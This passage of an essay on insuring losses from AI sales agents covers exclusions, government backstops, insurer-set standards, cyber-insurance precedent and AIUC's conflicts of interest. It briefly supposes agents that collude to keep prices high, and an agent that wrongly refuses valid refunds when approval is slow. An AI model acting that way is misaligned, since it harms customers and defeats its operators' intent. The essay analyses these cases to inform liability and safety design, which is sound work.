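The loss in the third row is difficult because it may have two causes. The model offered 10%, and the vendor's software failed to block the offer. An exclusion for any loss "arising out of" a model failure could apply even though a working limit would have prevented the loss. The seller should ask for an exclusion that applies only when the model failure was the sole cause.

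### Failures between companies' agents

A loss can occur even when no individual agent fails. Suppose the seller and a rival each let an agent undercut the other's copier price by 1%. Starting from $4,000, the price falls below $3,600 after 11 cuts. Each agent followed its instructions, neither model malfunctioned, and the two companies have no contract with each other, so the seller has nobody to claim from. Each company also has only its own half of the record.

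Trout and colleagues regard it as an open question how insurance policies should treat losses that arise from agents' interactions. They doubt that more than fifty people in the world study such failures full time. The seller's best protection against the price war is its own cap on discounts from a price that a manager has approved. If the two agents instead learned to keep prices high, customers might sue, but Embroker's wording excludes antitrust claims.

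### Who is still exposed

Small firms have the weakest protection against losses an insurer would consider modest. A shop that pays its vendor $3,000 a year may have a contract that caps the vendor's liability at $3,000. If the shop's agent makes a $20,000 mistake, a policy with a $25,000 deductible pays nothing, though the loss could be most of the year's profit. Lower deductibles would help, but assessing an AI agent currently takes insurers a lot of manual work, which Trout and colleagues expect many customers to find prohibitive.

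Companies outside the US and London markets have fewer policies to choose from. Testudo's and Cowbell's are for US companies, and Lloyd's insurers back Armilla's and Testudo's. Munich Re sells performance cover more widely, so the gap is smaller for a European company that can agree on a measurable error rate. Elsewhere, a company may have to find a locally licensed insurer willing to write its own policy wording.

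Customers may be unable to recover their losses if the company that used the agent becomes insolvent. A buyer who paid for a copier that never arrived may have no claim on the seller's insurance, because some policies, such as Embroker's, exclude claims arising from insolvency. Someone who lost money because of a careless statement made before the company failed has a better chance of recovering it, since the insolvency didn't cause that loss. The law firms in the resort case no longer existed, but the investors could still pursue an insurer because English solicitors must carry insurance that meets minimum terms. Companies that use AI sales agents generally don't have to carry such insurance.

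Large firms can absorb bigger losses than small firms, but they also have more at risk. Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage, and Trout and colleagues put the highest limits for stand-alone AI policies at $50 million, though the largest users will need 10 to 100 times that much. A large firm can buy from several insurers, but this adds little if they all exclude model failures. It is also best able to negotiate a higher cap or keep its own reserve.

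Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP supplies evidence to underwriters, says specialist policies mostly suit frequent losses of limited size. Hinton reports that Kenneally examined 357 public AI incidents and found that standard cyber controls would have fully prevented none of them and would not have helped at all in 329. Kenneally has a product to sell, and public incidents aren't a random sample, but passwords and software patches don't prevent a sales agent from quoting the wrong price.

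### Pooled cover and government support

Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading model developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, to cover each other against catastrophes. Members would have reason to watch each other's safety, as US nuclear operators do through their own mutual. But if a developer's contracts cap its liability at a year's fees, it owes its customers little after a faulty update, so the mutual would pay them little. The mutual would help the copier seller only if developers accepted more liability or it covered customers directly.

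Sellers could also pool money to cover these losses. That would work for independent mistakes, such as wrong price files. If the sellers all used the same model, one bad update could exhaust the pool.

Catastrophe bonds raise money from outside investors, who receive high interest but lose some or all of their capital if a specified disaster occurs. The bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, because the full sum must be set aside in advance and investors need a costly assessment of the risk.

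Governments could cover losses beyond what private insurers can bear. The Price-Anderson Act sets up such an arrangement for US nuclear power. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of losses from an accident, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government pays last. Trout and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes.

The main objection to government support is that it weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose that, in the running example, the government paid everything above the seller's $25,000 deductible, free of charge. The repeated error would then cost the seller an average of $1,250 a year, with or without the daily ceiling on discounts. The ceiling costs $3,000 a year in staff time and lost sales, so the seller would save money by removing it. Removing it would raise the government's average cost from $1,250 to $98,750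 a year.

Private insurance for the first layer reduces this problem. If an insurer covered the first $1 million and priced the risk accurately, removing a reliable ceiling would raise the seller's premium from about $2,100 to $83,300. Charging for the government's layer would also help. The US terrorism insurance programme is a subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness, whereas the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net income. Trout and colleagues also argue that governments tend to rescue important industries after a disaster anyway, so refusing to promise support doesn't remove the incentive problem.

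None of this justifies government cover for mistaken discounts. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to manage catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. A faulty update that cost 1,000 sellers $2 million each would total $2 billion, which is below that limit. Clearer aggregation clauses, narrower exclusions for model failures and better records would help the copier seller more than government cover, without public money.

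## Judging whether insurers' requirements can serve as a safety standard

A working daily ceiling on discounts cuts the copier seller's expected insurance claims from $50,000 to $1,250 a year, so its insurer has a good reason to ask for one. If most insurers asked for a ceiling and most sellers needed the insurance, it would become a de facto standard, with much the same effect as a legal requirement.

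If a control that insurers require has become a safety standard, outsiders should be able to see four signs of it. Most companies that use agents would need the control to get insurance, different insurers would require the same control, companies without it would lose money or customers, and courts or customers would refer to it. The table checks for these signs in three cases, including the mark of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods, and multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof such as a code sent to a phone.

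| Sign | UL mark | Multi-factor authentication | Action limits for AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most buyers need it | Yes | Often | No |
| Insurers apply it alike | Broadly | Broadly, after years of delay | No published common limit |
| Lacking it has a cost | Shops and insurers may refuse the product | Insurers may refuse cover | Mainly for a company that promised its insurer a limit |
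| Courts or customers use it | Both | Both, to some extent | A few customers ask for certificates |

Insurers are far from requiring action limits as standard. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in policies that never mention AI. A company with such a policy may never have answered an insurer's question about its agent.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI use in the US, but says it is "regulating by withdrawal". Insurers are indeed adding exclusions faster than they are publishing conditions for cover. An exclusion isn't a safety standard because it doesn't specify which control the seller should install.

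### The case for insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. A condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, gives their reasons. Insurers see many customers' losses, employ people to analyse them, and lose money if the analysis is wrong. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals.

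An insurer can also offer a lower premium for taking a precaution and let customers choose, whereas a law usually applies to everyone. The ceiling costs the copier seller $3,000 a year and might lower its premium from $83,300 to $10,200, so the seller would accept it. A business that would lose $150,000 of sales a year to the same ceiling could reasonably refuse it and pay the higher premium.

For this to give AI agents a safety standard, five things have to be true:

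1. Companies need the insurance.
2. Insurers can tell which customers have the controls.
3. The controls reduce losses.
4. Premiums reward the controls enough to change what companies do.
5. Competition doesn't push insurers to stop asking for them.

If each of the five had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third.

Some of what insurers demand only restores the care that customers would have taken without insurance, because insured customers lose less money when they are careless. An uninsured copier seller would save an average of $97,500 a year by installing a $3,000 ceiling, so it would already have one if it had done the calculation. An insurer that requires the ceiling would then make the seller no safer than it would have been without insurance.

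The insurer adds safety if the seller hasn't done the calculation, or doesn't realize that capping each order doesn't limit the total across orders. Ben-Shahar and Logue think this is common, because policyholders know which precautions they have taken but often can't work out what those precautions are worth. That seems right for small companies using their first agent.

### Electricity, anaesthesia and nuclear power

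Property insurers founded UL in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires they had to pay for. UL wrote standards, tested products and certified those that passed. Insurers, shops and wholesale buyers came to look for its mark, and electrical codes and court decisions later referred to its standards. This is the clearest case of insurers creating a safety standard, because they started and funded the laboratory.

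It is harder to say how many fires they prevented. Trout and colleagues give the example of a device that cuts the power when damaged wiring starts to spark. UL published a standard for it in 1996, and the US model electrical code required it in 1999. Engineers at a federal safety agency estimated that the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. But wiring, appliances and building rules also changed over that period, and UL no longer relies on insurers' money. The example is therefore better evidence for technical standards than for using insurers as regulators.

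In anaesthesia, insurers contributed information. Premiums for US anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, and malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded by studying confidential files from closed claims. The doctors turned the findings into recommended practices, and anaesthetists who adopted them paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%, though that share could also have fallen because other kinds of claim became more common.

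Trout and colleagues report that many people regard the claims research as a major cause of the improvement. It can't have been the only cause, because monitors that continuously measure blood oxygen also spread through operating theatres in the 1980s, and the professional society wrote the guidance. The insurers' main contribution was probably opening their files, which no single hospital could have matched.

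Nuclear insurers estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per year of reactor operation, which later proved roughly right, while a government report of the period put it at 1 in 20,000. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators formed a body that inspects its members' plants, and the industry's mutual insurer gives discounts for good results. Serious incidents then fell sharply, but federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to insurance.

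The nuclear case is also a poor model for copier sellers because they have little reason to inspect one another. The few dozen nuclear operators knew that one more accident could close all their plants, so each had a strong interest in inspecting the others. A copier seller loses nothing when a rival's agent gives away discounts.

In all three industries, the harm was also hard to hide. Someone notices a burnt house, a dead patient or a damaged reactor, and usually makes a claim. But many customers who get a wrong answer from an AI agent never find out it was wrong.

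Trout and colleagues point out that companies develop and replace AI agents in about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars. Insurers could therefore see the results of a new control much sooner. This helps only if what they learn still applies to later agents. A ceiling on total discounts will still be a good idea for the next model, but a finding about which arguments persuade an agent to give a discount may not apply.

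### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because the same companies buy it, often from the same insurers, to cover software failures. It also began with similar hopes. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to help the market grow, because it expected insurers to find the best security practices and charge lower premiums to companies that followed them.

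Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers asked dozens of questions about security but seldom checked the answers. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication while some old accounts still lacked it. Most insurers then based the premium on the customer's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower it.

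Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more positive and credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication normal. This is less impressive because they acted late. Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout and colleagues think that if insurers had agreed on minimum requirements before the surge, they could have softened it and spread multi-factor authentication much earlier. Even in 2024, multi-factor authentication could have prevented four of the six breaches that affected at least 100 million people each, according to figures in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026).

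Pain and Romanosky, writing for the Geneva Association, an insurers' body, collect the best evidence in insurers' favour. In one survey, 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In another, 76% had increased their security spending in order to apply. Security companies commissioned both surveys, and buying a product does not necessarily prevent a breach. More concretely, Allianz refused to insure an airport that lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access, among other weaknesses. In March 2024, insurers warned customers about a flaw in Citrix software and told them how to fix it.

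Pain and Romanosky describe the most useful evidence, a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen. Ning used a large US broker's records of cyber policies sold to companies between 2019 and 2022, along with each company's past incidents and a security score from an outside firm that scans for weaknesses. These scores are imperfect but help predict incidents.

Riskier companies were more likely to buy insurance. A company's own answers to a questionnaire made a clear difference to whether it obtained cover. Its outside score did not, and had no meaningful effect on the premium. Insurers protected themselves mainly by limiting how much cover they sold, especially to large companies.

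That counts against the idea that premiums reward good controls. However, the regressions on who obtained cover used only 2021 and 2022, and many insurers may not have had access to the scores. Ning also found no sign that companies became riskier after buying insurance, so the study supports neither the worry that insurance makes companies careless nor the hope that it makes them safer.

Insurers also learned less from their claims than they could have. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) attributes this partly to legal concerns. The lawyers whom insurers supply after a breach sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because the customer's opponents could use that record in court. Pain and Romanosky likewise find that investigators have reasons to avoid writing formal reports. The anaesthesia project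 depended on the kind of file that these lawyers prefer not to create.

Competition has since pushed cyber premiums down. Dyson (2026), writing for S&P Global in July, reports that they have been falling worldwide since the third quarter of 2023. UK prices fell by 7% on average, and by 19% for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion. Insurers were also adding cover, even though the number and cost of claims were rising. Those interviewed said that prices were still adequate and that they still turned customers away. But a Marsh broker called the UK market "a bit of a bloodbath", and an insurer in such a market seems unlikely to add an intrusive inspection that its rivals don't require.

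### Why a low loss ratio doesn't prove that customers are safer

The 29% loss ratio of the best-performing large US cyber insurers could mean that their customers had become safer, but higher prices or narrower cover could produce the same figure. Suppose an insurer starts with $100 million in premiums and $60 million in claims:

| What changes | Premiums | Claims | Loss ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
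| Nothing | $100 million | $60 million | 60% |
| Insurer doubles its prices | $200 million | $60 million | 30% |
| Insurer excludes half the losses | $100 million | $30 million | 30% |
| Customers halve their losses | $100 million | $30 million | 30% |
| Customers halve their losses and competition halves prices | $50 million | $30 million | 60% |

Only the last two rows involve safer customers, and in one of them the loss ratio doesn't improve. Judging whether insurance reduces harm would require comparing all the losses of similar companies, including losses that no policy covers. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance pays for only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses.

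### Whether the argument works for AI agents

Companies don't yet need AI insurance the way a homeowner with a mortgage needs fire insurance, but they do seem to want reassurance. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. As more ordinary policies exclude AI, more companies may have to buy separate cover, which would give insurers a better chance to set conditions.

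Insurers may not be looking closely at their customers' controls. Nearly half of surveyed Lloyd's underwriters thought that their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues see this as a serious disconnect. They accept that underwriters may have chosen better-run customers than average, but doubt that this explains the whole gap.

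The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a company can manage a simple chatbot adequately without a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The other half of the underwriters are more worrying, because they didn't say that their customers managed AI risk adequately, and presumably most of them were still insuring those customers.

Companies also report weaknesses in their AI security. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an Accenture survey in which only 20% of companies were confident that they could secure their generative AI models against cyber risks. In an IBM study, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for their AI systems.

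Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers will find AI even harder to assess than ordinary computer networks. That is true of a model's general behaviour, but an insurer can check a discount ceiling much more easily, by testing it with a deliberately wrong price. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe a cheaper method, in which the insurer accepts what customers write on the application form and investigates only those who later make a claim. A seller that falsely claimed to have a $25,000 ceiling would lose its cover when the insurer found from the logs that it had none. This deters lying, but it doesn't help when a seller honestly but wrongly believes its ceiling works.

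There is also better evidence that ceilings reduce losses than there is for most other controls, because a working ceiling limits the loss by arithmetic. The case for human approval is weaker, since the most careful group in Yan's experiment still let through 40% of the actions it should have stopped. Judging certificates would require comparing claims records from certified and uncertified agents, and the market is too young to have many.

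Premium discounts could give companies a stronger reason to set a ceiling than they gave them to invest in cybersecurity. Pain and Romanosky give the example of a company that could save $10,000 on its premium by spending $100,000 on security. The company would not make that investment. The copier seller's ceiling costs $3,000 and could save it over $70,000, provided the insurer bases the premium on the ceiling rather than the seller's revenue.

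Competition is more likely to make insurers drop the testing requirement for small customers than for large ones. Suppose an independent test of the ceiling costs $4,000 and reduces a seller's premium to $2,900, for a total of $6,900. An insurer that relies on a questionnaire charges $10,200, so the seller should prefer the test. A seller with a tenth of the exposure would pay $4,290 with the test and $1,020 without it, and would choose the questionnaire. Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and clients pressed cyber insurers to keep their checks light, and small AI customers will probably do the same.

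The most likely standard from insurers is therefore a narrow one, requiring larger companies to prove that their agents can't exceed a total limit on discounts, refunds or payments. Schwarcz and Wolff write that insurance "almost certainly won't" make AI safer. That seems too strong for this kind of control, but reasonable for risks that are harder to measure or cap.

Insurers could do better by sharing data, but each has a reason to keep its own data private. Large cyber insurers didn't form a company to pool their data until 2021. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to have less to lose from sharing, because their data goes out of date in months and a list of wrong answers, unlike a list of security weaknesses, doesn't help attackers.

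### AIUC's overlapping roles

AIUC publishes AIUC-1, certifies companies against it and arranges their insurance. It also employs the lead author of the report by Trout and colleagues, which recommends that insurers reward companies for adopting robust standards. The report's disclosure note gives the number of authors employed by AIUC as three, but its author list shows four.

This doesn't make the report wrong. It applies the same criteria to all four standards it compares, lists AIUC-1's disadvantages, and states that the other authors take no position on AIUC-1's merits. But it is also the source of most of the favourable history above, which supports AIUC's business. A history written by Schwarcz and Wolff would include fewer successes. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by AIUC's founders and the same lead author (Trout, Dattani and Kvist), argues that insurance could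 do for AI what Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance did for Philadelphia.

These roles could give AIUC conflicting incentives. A company that sells certificates gains by passing more applicants, while one that pays claims gains by failing the bad ones, which is the usual argument for trusting insurers to set standards. AIUC's incentives therefore depend on who pays when a certified agent makes an expensive mistake. If other insurers carry the risk and AIUC earns fees, the losses would hurt AIUC only indirectly, because those insurers might stop working with it.

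AIUC might also favour requirements that create work for testers. Outside tests every three months are sensible because the technology changes quickly, but they also give testers a regular income. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, recommends considering outside assessment when an agent has substantial autonomy or a company lacks the expertise to check its own agent. The submission's example of how to control refunds uses AIUC-1's numbered controls, but it also says that authorities need not prescribe any particular certification framework and that the company using the agent should decide whether the risk is acceptable.

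An insurer considering AIUC-1 could reduce the conflict by having a different firm repeat a sample of the tests, and by asking how many applicants fail. It could also keep its own record of claims from certified and uncertified customers. If certified customers don't claim less after a few years, the insurer should stop giving them a discount.

### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

A standard can matter in court even if no law requires it. When a customer claims that a company made a careless statement, the court has to decide what a careful company would have done, and it can start from a widely used standard. Trout and colleagues hope for a loop in which insurers ask for a control, more companies adopt it, and courts begin to expect it.

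A certificate would rarely decide the case. US courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the chance of that harm (the Hand formula, named after a judge). Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the seller's agent describes a false rebate to 5,000 customers, who lose $150 each. A weekly check of the agent's answers would cost $3,000 a year and catch the error after 250 customers:

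5% × (5,000 − 250) × $150 = $35,625

The check costs $3,000 and prevents an average of $35,625 of harm a year, so a seller that didn't do it looks careless. It would look careless even if it held a certificate and no insurer had ever asked for the check.

The seller's weekly reports would support its defence if they showed no errors, but a report that recorded the false rebate in March would be very damaging if the agent was still offering it in June. Lawyers in cyber cases discouraged written findings because they worried about this kind of evidence. A seller that keeps such reports has to act on any errors they record.

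Legislators could give standards more force. Some proposals would give certified companies a defence to negligence claims. Others would have the government license private bodies to test AI products, and courts would presume that companies whose products pass had met their duty of care. Either approach would make the law more predictable, which insurers value because one court ruling can change what all their customers owe. But the law might adopt a weak standard too early. If capping each order at $400 were enough for the defence, a company could repeat a harmful error thousands of times and still use it.

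None of this helps with the 5,000 discounted copiers, because the customers' claims there rest on contracts.

### An agent that wrongly refuses refunds

An insurer's requirements are least likely to protect customers from mistakes that save the company money. Suppose the seller's agent wrongly refuses 1,000 valid refunds a year, worth $150 each. Customers lose $150,000, which the seller keeps. Perhaps 20 of them bring claims, for $3,000 in total. Every claim is below the $25,000 deductible, so the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to ask about refusals.

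Action limits could make this worse. If the insurer requires a manager to approve every refund above $100, an agent may refuse those refunds when approval is slow or unavailable, and it would look very safe in the insurer's data.

The problem is general, because insurers care about the harm they pay for. Ben-Shahar and Logue give car insurance as an example. An insurer that covers only its own customers' injuries has reason to favour large, heavy vehicles, which protect the people inside but do more damage to everyone else. An insurer that also pays the other driver must account for that damage. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), which the Institute for Law & AI published as its authors' own views, makes a similar point about AI companies. It criticises a Californian working group's draft report for suggesting that insurance alone would make these companies bear the costs they cause,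 and argues that insurance probably won't work without liability.

The seller is legally liable for the refunds, but that liability has little effect if nobody enforces it. Jake Moffatt had to take Air Canada to a tribunal to recover C$812, and most people would have given up. A class action could combine the 1,000 claims if the seller's terms don't prohibit one. The insurer might still refuse to pay, arguing that money the seller already owed its customers isn't an insured loss.

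A payment firm is better placed to notice repeated mistakes by a seller's agent. If it had to refund 300 of the copier seller's customers, it would soon ask the seller what its agent was doing. Ben-Shahar and Logue suggest insurance that pays the customer and then puts pressure on the seller. Partial versions already exist, such as PayPal's buyer protection and eBay Motors' fund for defrauded car buyers, which pays up to $50,000. eBay charges sellers for its programme and can expel those who break their promises.

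A safety standard for refund agents should also count wrongful refusals, as Chen's simulated refund desk did. The seller could have someone review 100 refusals a month. If 20 were wrong, the seller would know it had a serious problem long before any insurer did. But an insurer has little reason to pay for that review, so a consumer regulator, a payment firm or the seller's own customers would probably have to require it.

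### Harms that action limits don't address

Action limits restrict transactions, so they can't prevent harm from what an agent says or from transactions that look normal. An agent can stay within its spending limit and still fail to get help for a suicidal user, give customers 10% off in rich neighbourhoods but not in poor ones, or tell customers that a rival is going bankrupt.

A criminal who uses an agent to write malware won't apply for insurance, and Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal use. Some other harms, such as widespread job losses, never lead to a claim because no court would hold a particular company responsible. Limits on refunds also have almost no bearing on the gravest risks that AI researchers discuss, such as losing control of an advanced system or helping someone to make a biological weapon.

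Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want governments to require reporting and testing without waiting for insurers. They approve of California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law that makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards. They regret how long governments took to require reporting in cybersecurity. California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to disclose breaches of personal data, but Congress did not pass a broader reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022.

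Reporting rules would also help insurers. An insurer that covers 100 sellers can't tell within a year whether each seller's annual chance of a repeated error is 1% or 3%. If 10,000 sellers had to report such errors, the insurer would expect about 100 reports a year at 1% and 300 at 3%, and could set its premiums to match.
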